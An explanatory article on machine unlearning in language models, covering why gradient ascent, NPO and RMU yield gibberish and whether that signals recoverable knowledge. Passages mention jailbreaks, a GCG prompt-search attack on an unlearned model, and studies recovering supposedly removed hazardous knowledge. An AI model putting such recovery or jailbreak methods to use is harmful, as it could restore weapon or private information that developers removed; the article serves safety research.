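# Gibberish outputs after LLM unlearning, and whether they show that the forgotten information can still be extracted

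## What is unlearning, and what does gibberish look like?

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen material had never been in its training data. For large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge text collections to predict the next word or word fragment, the aim is to stop the model from producing certain facts, passages or instructions while otherwise working as before. As a side effect of many unlearning methods, the model responds to questions about the removed material with a string of broken words or a single word repeated over and over, though it still answers ordinary questions normally.

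Privacy law is one reason to want unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals the right to have their personal data erased, for instance after they withdraw consent, and LLMs sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text. Copyright is another reason. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that they trained their models on its articles. In *SoK*, a survey of LLM unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the interest in unlearning to such legal pressure.

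Safety researchers instead want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that attackers can get around refusals with specially designed prompts, known as jailbreaks, but that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Their argument depends on the knowledge being gone rather than just hard to reach.

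### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The *forget set* contains the examples whose content the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples on which it should behave as before. The clean way to unlearn is to remove the forget set from the training data and retrain from scratch. The resulting *retrained model* is the standard for successful unlearning because it cannot have kept anything from text it never processed.

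Developers can rarely retrain an LLM to remove data, because the training corpus runs to trillions of word fragments and each deletion request would mean repeating the whole run. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, call retraining computationally infeasible for models of this size. Practical methods therefore adjust the existing weights with brief further training. Ren and colleagues define the goal as a model whose distribution of outputs is as close as possible to that of the retrained model.

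Most of these methods minimise an objective with two parts, which Chen and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) \;+\; \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from its old behaviour on the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises when the model gets worse on the retain set, and is often the ordinary training loss on those examples. The coefficient γ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss; at γ = 0, the objective has no term to preserve the model's other abilities.

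Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also raises it, but pushes less strongly as the text becomes improbable. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector.

The formula doesn't include the retrained model because the developer does not have one. The forget losses of GA, NPO and RMU specify what the model should move away from or scramble, but not what it should write in place of the old answer. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the nonsense they saw from NPO to the lack of any training example of an acceptable reply to a forget-set question.

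### TOFU, WMDP and MMLU

Much of the evidence comes from a few standard tests. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, to stand in for private people whom a training corpus mentions once or twice. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, making a retrained model takes little compute; experimenters just fine-tune a fresh copy on the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls *TOFU* the de facto testbed for LLM unlearning.

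Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to the dangerous material, so publishing them gives attackers little help. There is no retrained model for comparison, and Li and colleagues treat 25% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, as the sign that a model has lost its knowledge of the subject.

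MMLU measures what knowledge the model has kept after unlearning. It was introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) and has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Chance accuracy is again 25%.

Researchers usually use WMDP and MMLU together, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs them. Li and colleagues, for example, got a good result on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with CUT, the forerunner of RMU. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, so these scores don't show what the model writes in response to an open question.

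### Five kinds of reply

One of the questions in TOFU is "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" Hsiao is an invented author, and the dataset's answer is that her father is a civil engineer. If she is in the forget set, the model's reply after unlearning can take any of these forms.

| Kind of reply | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer | "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer." | The dataset's own answer |
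| A fluent wrong answer | "Her father was a well-known actor" | A model unlearned by Mekala and colleagues' method, asked about both parents |
| A refusal | "I do not know the answer" | A reply that Maini and colleagues trained models to give |
| A blank | No text at all | The model ends its reply before the first word |
| Gibberish | "bHs she San's his el friend/li/g the link' link's" | A model unlearned with NPO, from Mekala and colleagues |

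Gibberish here means text that is ungrammatical, repetitive or meaningless. A reply can start sensibly and then turn into gibberish. When Maini and colleagues asked one of their unlearned models about the future plans of another invented author, the reply opened with a plausible phrase about a successful book series and then turned into "running running running". Other replies are grammatical but don't answer the question. Mekala and colleagues found that some models changed the name of the author they were asked about, and the researchers counted this separately from nonsense. We group such replies with fluent wrong answers, though a user may find them just as odd as gibberish.

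RMU produces its own kind of gibberish. Chen and colleagues applied RMU to Yi-34B, a larger open model, and then asked it one of the hazardous WMDP questions. The reply contained scraps of the question and ended in "Answer Answer Answer Answer". When asked an MMLU question about clustering algorithms, the same model explained each option in a clear sentence and chose the right one.

### Confined gibberish, collapse and over-forgetting

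That contrast separates gibberish confined to the forget set from *catastrophic collapse*, in which the model loses its ability on all prompts. Mekala and colleagues produced both when making the same 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forget 20 TOFU authors. They scored the results with TOFU's *model utility*, which combines performance on everything except the forget set, and with *forget utility*, the share of forget-set replies that a second LLM judges coherent and consistent with the question.

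| Model | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| After GA with a retain loss | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| After GA alone | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After GA with a retain loss, the model performed as well as before on other subjects but wrote almost nothing sensible about the forgotten authors. GA alone destroyed its performance on other subjects too. A user who asked only forget-set questions could not tell these outcomes apart, so a claim that gibberish is confined to the forget set always needs a check on other prompts.

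The outcome depends on more than the method. On an older, larger Llama 2 model with the same 20 authors to forget, GA alone cut model utility from 0.62 to 0.35 but left 97% of the forget-set replies sensible.

The damage from unlearning can also fall between staying within the forget set and spreading to everything, and it tends to be worse for subjects closer to the forget set. Maini and colleagues tracked a Llama 2 model as it unlearned ten invented authors with GA and a retain loss. Its answers about the remaining invented authors deteriorated sharply along with those about the forgotten ones, its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its answers about general world facts hardly changed. In other runs, gibberish appeared in answers to all four groups of questions after only two passes over the forget set, even though the training included retain data.

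Whether gibberish counts as a failure depends on how a model never trained on the forgotten material would reply. Such a model would normally reply in fluent prose. An LLM that was never trained on text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa can still recognise a question about somebody's father and write a grammatical sentence that names some profession, or state that it does not know. In the table above, the retrained model wrote sensible replies to 99% of the questions about authors it had never seen, though many of the facts in them were presumably false.

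*Over-forgetting* means that an unlearned model does worse on the forget set than the retrained model, which never saw the material. One measure is ROUGE, a word-overlap score that here runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of the true answer's wording appears in the reply. Maini and colleagues found that Llama 2 scored 0.98 on samples of the TOFU questions after fine-tuning on the authors. Before fine-tuning, when it knew nothing about them, it still scored 0.36, because a fluent guess repeats the author's name and much of the expected phrasing. A score near zero is therefore worse than that of a model that never learned about the authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that, on TOFU, models unlearned with the standard methods scored significantly lower than the retrained model on the forget set and gave mostly nonsensical replies.

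The term "over-forgetting" can mislead because it describes only a model's behaviour. A model that gives worse answers than one that never learned the information may still have the old answer stored in its weights.

### Three claims about gibberish

Researchers draw conclusions from gibberish replies that differ widely in strength. The weakest is that gibberish makes the model less useful. Mekala and colleagues hold that an LLM should give at least a plausible and coherent reply to a question about someone it has never encountered, so they count gibberish as a loss of quality even when the model was meant to forget the facts. This claim can be tested by comparing the unlearned model's replies with the retrained model's, and the TOFU figures above already provide much of that evidence.

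Even if nobody needs a helpful reply to a question about building a weapon, the damage extends beyond the hazardous material. In Li and colleagues' experiments, CUT largely preserved accuracy on college biology and college computer science but greatly lowered it on introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders have good reason to ask about.

A stronger claim is that gibberish reveals that unlearning took place. Mekala and colleagues warn that it may expose details of the unlearning process, and Chen and colleagues use the term *unlearning trace* for a measurable difference in outputs or activations that identifies a model as unlearned. A few odd replies are not enough to establish this claim. It requires evidence that an observer can distinguish unlearned models from untouched ones more often than chance, along with a specification of what the observer may ask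 and see. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker with many open models to choose from could concentrate on those that had something removed. But detecting that a model has unlearned information is still far from recovering that information.

The claim that matters most for privacy and safety is that gibberish is a sign that the forgotten information is still in the weights and that someone could extract it by prompting the model, changing its activations or training it further. There is some reason to suspect this. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which jailbreaks or a little fine-tuning brought back supposedly removed information. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended only to suppress it in the output, and they note findings that many of the removal methods may in practice only suppress it. The gibberish itself also sometimes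 contains part of the answer. When Mekala and colleagues asked for the full name of an invented author, Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary, a model unlearned with GA and a retain loss gave a reply that included "Jad Ambro Liter Liter Liter".

Still, a model can produce gibberish without containing any recoverable information, as a network with random weights does. A model that replies fluently can also retain the information it was meant to forget. Mekala and colleagues trained a model only on invented alternative answers, without training it to avoid the true ones. It replied sensibly to about 95% of the forget-set questions, but a statistical test on the probabilities it gave to true and false answers easily distinguished it from the retrained model, and they concluded that this training had not removed the knowledge. To show that gibberish is a sign of recoverable information, an experiment would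 have to extract more from models that produce gibberish than from comparable models that reply fluently, with a retrained model as a control for lucky guesses and quick relearning.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, took gibberish as a sign that unlearning was resilient. They attacked Yi-34B with GCG, an automated search for prompt text that defeats a model's safeguards, using one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but against the model unlearned with CUT it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours of computing. Their inference is reasonable for that attack on those two prompts, but a different attack might still have found the answers.

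## Why does pushing down the probability of a text produce gibberish?

An LLM writes one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each position it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. GA and NPO both lower this product for the answers in the forget set. The lost probability has to go to other text, and neither method controls which text receives it.

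### The gradient ascent loss

Ordinary training minimises the prediction loss −log π_θ(y|x), where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to answer y after prompt x. GA maximises that loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising its negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}$ is the average over the forget set. Researchers use GA in the hope that raising the loss will undo the gradient descent that taught the model those answers. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that GA moves the weights along a new path instead of reversing the original training, and that it leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

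Ordinary training also has a lower limit on its loss, which GA lacks. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the prediction loss cannot fall below 0. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) uses this limit in its proof that ordinary training converges. But a probability can get arbitrarily close to 0, so its logarithm can fall towards minus infinity, and the GA loss falls with it. Cutting an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the GA loss by 6.9. Cutting it again to one in a billion lowers the loss by another 6.9, although no user could notice the difference.

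Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, worked out what this does to the updates, using a simple classifier. For a label l with logit $z_l$ and probability $p_l$, the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_l = z_l - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_l}{\partial z_l} = 1 - p_l$$

In their classifier the logit is the product of the label's weights $\theta_l$ and an input vector x, so the gradient of the GA loss on one example is

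$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{GA} = (1 - p_l)\,x$$

The GA gradient contains the factor 1 − $p_l$, so it is small while the model still gives the answer a high probability. Once the model has forgotten the example, $p_l$ is close to 0 and the gradient is approximately x. It stays that size however many further updates follow. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, but there $p_l$ approaches 1, so the updates shrink as the model learns.

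Zhang and colleagues called this outcome *catastrophic collapse*. When they used GA alone to make a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, its performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero. Its similarity to the retrained model briefly improved, then fell too. The model's outputs quickly diverged from the original model's, and it began to write gibberish.

### A worked example with three tokens

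Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 0, and the first token is the answer to forget. Their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A GA step of size 1 lowers the first logit by 1 minus its token's probability, or 0.133, and raises each of the other logits by that token's probability, so the second logit rises by 0.117 and the third by 0.016. The table repeats the step, treating the logits as numbers that can move freely.

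| GA steps | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 2.00, 0.00 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 1 | 3.87, 2.12, 0.02 | 0.837, 0.145, 0.018 |
| 5 | 2.83, 3.07, 0.10 | 0.428, 0.544, 0.028 |
| 10 | −1.49, 7.31, 0.18 | 0.0002, 0.999, 0.0008 |

The runner-up overtakes the old answer at the fifth step and has nearly all the probability by the tenth. After that, every step still lowers the old answer's logit by almost 1 and raises the runner-up's by almost 1, although the model's choice of token no longer changes.

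This concentration on the runner-up is an instance of the *squeezing effect*, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses in general form. When an update takes probability away from the penalised output, most of it goes to whichever other output was already most likely. The effect gets stronger as the penalised output becomes less likely. In the example, the third token's probability falls from 0.028 to 0.0008 between the fifth and tenth steps, even though GA never penalises that token.

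GA can also lower its loss without lowering the target's own logits much. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that boosting the logits of other tokens makes the target's probability collapse just as well. According to *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), this makes GA an inefficient way to unlearn when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, because the update mostly boosts other tokens.

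The old answer ends up with the lowest of the three logits, below a token that was never likely. Nothing in retraining would push the old answer that low. Someone who could read the logits might therefore identify the removed answer from its unusually low score, although in a real vocabulary many irrelevant tokens also have very low scores.

An LLM that behaved like this example would reply with its second choice, confidently and in good grammar, and unlearned models sometimes do. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to forget 20 TOFU authors. When they asked the NPO version in which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes, it replied "She mainly writes in English", which rewords the answer it was supposed to forget. They attribute such replies to the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from a sentence moves to its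 most likely alternatives, often paraphrases of it. But when asked about the professions of another author's parents, the GA version of the same model wrote the word "always" hundreds of times.

### From a confident runner-up to gibberish

An LLM computes all its logits from shared weights, so training can't adjust them one position at a time as the example does. In Zhang and colleagues' classifier, a GA step of size η on a forgotten input x changes the same label's logit on another input x′ by about −η x·x′. The step therefore lowers that logit on every input whose vector has a positive dot product with x, and questions about two authors' parents probably have very similar vectors. The boost to the alternatives also spreads to similar inputs. If one token becomes the likely alternative at many positions, each update boosts it at all of them, which may be why GA produces "always always always".

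GA can also penalise the replacements it has just promoted. In Li, Wang and colleagues' example, the forgotten father was a mechanic. Suppose "carpenter" becomes the most likely profession instead. If another father in the forget set's 400 answers was a carpenter, GA pushes that word down too, and because the weights are shared, it does so for both authors. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the indiscriminate suppression of target tokens by GA and NPO a "probability seesaw". They blame it for the replies' shrunken vocabulary and poor fit to the question.

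GA penalises many tokens that don't reveal the information to be forgotten. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer" the loss covers "The", "of", "is" and "a" as well as "civil engineer". A retrained model would use those common words too. They recur in hundreds of forget-set answers, while each fact appears only a few times, so GA penalises them far more often.

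Several recent papers identify this as a flaw in GA-style losses. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek et al., 2026) argues that applying a forgetting loss uniformly to all tokens damages the model unnecessarily, and gives more weight to tokens for which the model has several plausible alternatives. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) assumes, but doesn't prove, that updates from factual tokens are signal and those from structural tokens are mostly noise. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It used ground-truth labels to restrict the penalty to tokens specific to the forget set, which substantially improved the trade-off between forgetting and retention, though such labels are rarely available in practice.

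Facts and grammar are also hard to separate, so even a method designed to spare ordinary words penalises some of them. The method in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) selects tokens by comparing two assistant models trained on different parts of the data. It then applies GA to the five-token sequences around each selected token as well, because this helped remove the whole phrase in preliminary experiments.

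The damage grows because the updates continue after the model has forgotten a fact. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* notes that each text needs a different number of updates, but gradient ascent (GA) treats them all the same. By the time the model forgets the text that needs the most updates, GA has pushed the probability of the others far lower than forgetting required. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), this is why practitioners usually run GA for only a few passes over the data.

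An early experiment shows how hard it is to choose a stopping point by watching the loss. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) applied GA to harmful question-and-answer pairs with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches, the loss on those pairs had risen above 60, whereas blind guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 per token. The model still gave harmful replies to harmful prompts. After about 1,000 batches, it replied to the same prompts with only whitespace. In a failed run of similar length, the model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked about the languages of Europe, it repeated "### Answer:".

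After 200 batches, the model had become extremely unlikely to produce the harmful texts in the forget set, but it could still produce similar ones. A very low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. The whitespace it produced later is no better evidence, because all the causes above can damage the model's ability to express an answer whether or not the association between question and answer remains in the weights.

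### How NPO weakens the push

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to stop the updates from continuing at full strength. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. NPO treats the forget-set answer as the rejected reply and drops the preferred reply. Let r be the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the original model:

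$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right]$$

The positive constant β controls how quickly the push fades. As r goes to 0 the loss approaches 0, so unlike the GA loss it has a floor. Its gradient is the GA gradient for each example multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

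At the start, r and the weight are both 1, so the first NPO step is the same as a GA step. With β = 0.1, the weight drops to about 0.54 when r reaches e⁻¹⁰ and about 0.013 when r reaches e⁻⁵⁰. As β approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 for every r, so NPO becomes GA.

The floor doesn't give NPO a stopping point, because r can always get a little smaller. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in two-class logistic regression with nearly unrelated inputs, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps moves the weights about ten times as far under GA, but in the long run adds only a fixed distance under NPO. Requiring nearly unrelated inputs rules out the overlap between prompts that spreads damage through an LLM, so the theorem explains why NPO collapses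 more slowly but does not show that the model's replies will be fluent.

### GA and NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, with ten passes over the forget set and five random seeds. They measured forgetting with TOFU's *forget quality*, the p-value of a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models differ in how strongly they favour true answers over false ones. They counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

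| Authors to forget | GA, with or without a retain loss | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | Best at the sixth update, then a steep decline | Near-perfect forget quality, competitive utility |
| 10 (5%) | Never above 0.05 | Above 0.05 |
| 20 (10%) | Never above 0.05 | Above 0.05 with good utility if combined with a retain loss |
| 100 (50%) | Below NPO with a retain loss | About 0.001 with a retain loss at its default weight; above 0.05 after tuning |

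Forgetting 50% of the authors was a new task, as earlier methods already struggled with 10%. NPO passed the threshold on this task only after Zhang and colleagues raised the retain loss's weight from 1 to 5, which also kept model utility above 0.55. With a weight of 12, NPO passed the threshold even at 90%.

These results show that NPO is far more stable than GA, but not how well it forgets. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to find a difference between the two models, not that they behave alike. In the comparison on the three smaller tasks, Zhang and colleagues took each method's score from the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which a developer couldn't identify without a retrained model. For the tasks beyond 10%, they computed forget quality on the standard set of 20 authors instead of on everyone the model had to forget.

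Forget quality also depends on the probabilities of answers that the experimenters supply, so it does not measure the text that the model writes. Zhang and colleagues showed sample replies in which NPO with a retain loss produced wrong answers in complete sentences, and they reported that NPO's replies were more readable than GA's. But a few samples can't show how often NPO produces such replies, and Mekala and colleagues later got a lot of nonsense from it.

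### Later analyses of unbounded losses

Work from 2025 and 2026 has generalised the case against GA's loss. Zhang and colleagues' constant gradient comes from a classifier with a single layer of weights. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) analyses networks with several layers and proves that, under GA, both weights and gradients can grow without limit. The gradient for one layer involves the weights of other layers, so larger weights can lead to larger updates, which can make the weights larger still. The theorems cover GA alone, without the stabilising effect of a retain loss.

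*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves plain GA out of its comparison of 14 methods because the loss has no point at which the updates would stop. When the paper tested GA, the model's loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, model utility fell to 0.000 and the output turned to noise. Newer losses have a stopping point. For instance, the loss in *BLADE* (2026) has a gradient of exactly zero once the model is uncertain enough about the next token.

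GA has no endpoint, but not every run collapses, because how far it goes depends on the forget-set size, the learning rate and the number of updates. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used GA to make Llama-2-7B forget two TOFU authors, and model utility fell only from 0.624 to 0.599. The word overlap between its replies and the forgotten answers was 0.48, somewhat above the retrained model's 0.41. The forget set was so small that the run ended before GA could do much damage.

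### Why NPO still produces nonsense

Li, Wang and colleagues describe NPO as GA with a separate weight for each example. The weight changes the strength of the update, but all the tokens in an answer share it, so "is" and "a" get the same relative penalty as "civil engineer".

NPO's weight also stays large until r is very small. In the three-token example, the answer is a single token, and r has fallen to about e⁻⁸·⁷ by the last row of the table. With β = 0.1, the weight would still be 0.59 there, even though the runner-up already has 99.9% of the probability. For longer answers, r is a product over many tokens, so it falls faster. In a ten-token answer, r reaches e⁻⁵⁰ when the average token has dropped to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of its original probability. By then NPO has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability, but a grammar word that has lost that much of its probability is no longer a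 likely choice.

Mekala and colleagues identified a more basic problem, the lack of any example of an acceptable reply. DPO's loss rewards a particular alternative, whereas NPO's loss is equally low whether the probability moves to another profession, to "I don't know" or to a string of word fragments. A model may still reply fluently, since its earlier training made fluent text likely. But once the updates have damaged that tendency, the forget loss has no term to restore it.

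Yao and colleagues chose this kind of objective deliberately. Harmful replies are easy to collect from user reports or testers, while good replies usually require human writers. They argued that a developer with only harmful examples has no information about what a desirable reply looks like, and that stopping the harmful ones should come first. They explicitly accepted nonsensical strings as a result. Gibberish may be good enough for a company that wants to block harmful replies at low cost, but it fails the stricter standard of matching a retrained model.

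### What a retain loss can and cannot repair

A retain loss gives the model positive examples, but only for prompts outside the forget set. If GA or NPO updates lower the probability of the word "is", the retain examples raise it again in their own contexts. Because the same weights are used for all prompts, this can also partly restore the word's probability on forget-set prompts.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they unlearned 20 authors with NPO and varied the weight of the retain loss. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 improved model utility, as they expected, but it also improved forget quality. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence templates and linguistic structure while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model writes a familiar kind of sentence with the wrong name or profession. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 continued to improve utility but reduced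 forget quality, possibly because the retain loss began to outweigh NPO.

Adding a retain loss often does not restore fluency on forget-set prompts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the fluency of Llama-2-7B-chat's replies from 1 to 5 after the model had unlearned 20 TOFU authors. They tried two retain losses, the ordinary prediction loss and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) loss, which penalises any divergence from the original model's output probabilities on retain prompts.

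| Method | Fluency, forget set | Fluency, retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| GA, ordinary retain loss | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| GA, KL retain loss | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 1.25 | 3.80 |
| NPO, KL retain loss | 3.76 | 3.60 |

With the ordinary retain loss, NPO kept the model fairly fluent on the retain set but not on the forget set. The KL version of that loss made NPO's forget-set replies much more fluent. But by Xu and colleagues' measure, the share of forget-set answers that the model had forgotten dropped from 100% to 68%, and the share of retained answers that it still knew dropped from 54% to 35%. Some of the extra fluency may reflect weaker unlearning. The KL loss did not make GA's replies more fluent, and almost all of them were unreadable on both sets.

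GA's results are so poor because the combined objective can fall without limit even with a retain loss. The retain loss can't go below 0, but the GA loss can keep falling. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* says the combination can settle where the two forces balance, but on the edge of a cliff. Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the GA term tends to dominate the updates, in which case the retain examples have little influence.

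Even a well-balanced retain loss includes no example of a good reply about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Pang and colleagues combine each forget-set example with ordinary answers to similar questions, or with safe replies such as "I don't know". This gives the updates a good reply to move toward, where otherwise they only push away from the old answer. On OPT-2.7B, another small open model, the best setting raised forget quality to 0.40, from 0.05 with plain GA. On Llama-2-7B it didn't improve forget quality, which suggests that adding positive examples doesn't by itself bring a model close to the retrained one.

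## Why does scrambling a model's internal activations produce gibberish?

GA and NPO act on the model's output probabilities. RMU instead corrupts the activations passed between layers while the model reads forget-set text, so the later layers receive little usable information for generating a reply.

### The residual stream

An LLM passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Zephyr-7B. It keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. This vector has 5,120 entries in one model described in the blog post *Shipping a Behaviour Change in 20 Kilobytes*. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

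The model's activations at a given layer are the values of the stream there. Later layers get all their information about the prompt from those activations, so overwriting the stream partway through leaves them with no information about the question.

### RMU step by step

The developer first chooses a layer ℓ, usually an early one. Li and colleagues used layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and layer 15 in Yi-34B. The developer then draws each entry of a vector u at random between 0 and 1, rescales the vector to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. A coefficient c sets the length of the target vector, c·u. The forget loss is the average squared distance between that target and the activations on forget-set text:

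$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_\theta(t) - c\,u\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the model's activation vector at layer ℓ for token t, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the text. The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the activation $M_0(t)$ of the original model on the same token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_\theta(t) - M_0(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

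Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, with α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues updated only the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, in layers ℓ−2 to ℓ. They tried 150, 300 and 500 updates, alternating between biosecurity and cybersecurity.

The forget set for RMU contained biology papers and passages from GitHub about hacking. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts to use as retain data, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Closely related retain text could reteach the model some of the removed knowledge.

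Unlike GA's loss, RMU's forget loss has a minimum, because it is a squared distance and can't fall below 0. Its gradient also shrinks as the activations approach their target. But the target has no meaning, because its direction is random. RMU's predecessor, CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues switched to a random direction after finding in later tests that CUT worked by making the activations larger, whatever their direction.

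### From a large vector to a meaningless reply

If training succeeds, every token of a hazardous question has nearly the same vector at layer ℓ. The layers above still have their original weights, but their input is now unlike anything ordinary text produces.

Li and colleagues report that larger activations are hard for later layers to process. This is probably because models of this kind rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. Suppose the useful part of the vector has length 1 and training adds a perpendicular vector of length 6. The total length is then √37 ≈ 6.1, so after rescaling the useful part is only 16% of its former size. The original information could still be in the stream but have little effect on the output.

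*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, compared Zephyr-7B with the unlearned version that Li and colleagues released. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations diverged sharply from the start of layer 8, which receives the output of layer 7, and the unlearned model's activations were much larger there. The note describes this as flooding the residual stream with "junk". When asked about drug resistance in influenza, the unlearned model wrote "The" twice, followed by blank lines.

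### The argument about token confidence

A mathematical account comes from Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assume that in a well-unlearned model, the activation for every forget-set token is the target plus a small random error:

$$h = c\,u + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I)$$

Let g be the combined computation of the later layers and W the matrix that turns its result into logits. The logits for the next token are then W g(c·u + ε). Because ε is small, a straight-line approximation of g around c·u is close enough, and a linear function of normally distributed noise is also normally distributed. This gives

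$$\text{logits} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(W g(z),\; \eta\, W \nabla g(z)^\top \nabla g(z)\, W^\top\right), \qquad z = c\,u$$

The mean W g(z) is the same for every forget-set prompt, so the prompt can affect the logits only through ε, which the derivation treats as noise. Dang and colleagues hypothesise that such random logits indicate low confidence, which leads the model to give wrong or nonsensical replies.

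The derivation shows that the logits stop depending on the prompt, but not that the model becomes less confident. Fixed logits could strongly favour one token, and a model that confidently predicted the same token for every prompt would also write gibberish. That would fit replies such as "Answer Answer Answer Answer" well.

Dang and colleagues also suggest that a larger c could make the logits more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But RMU draws the random vector u only once per training run, so that variance describes differences between runs, not between prompts in one model. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

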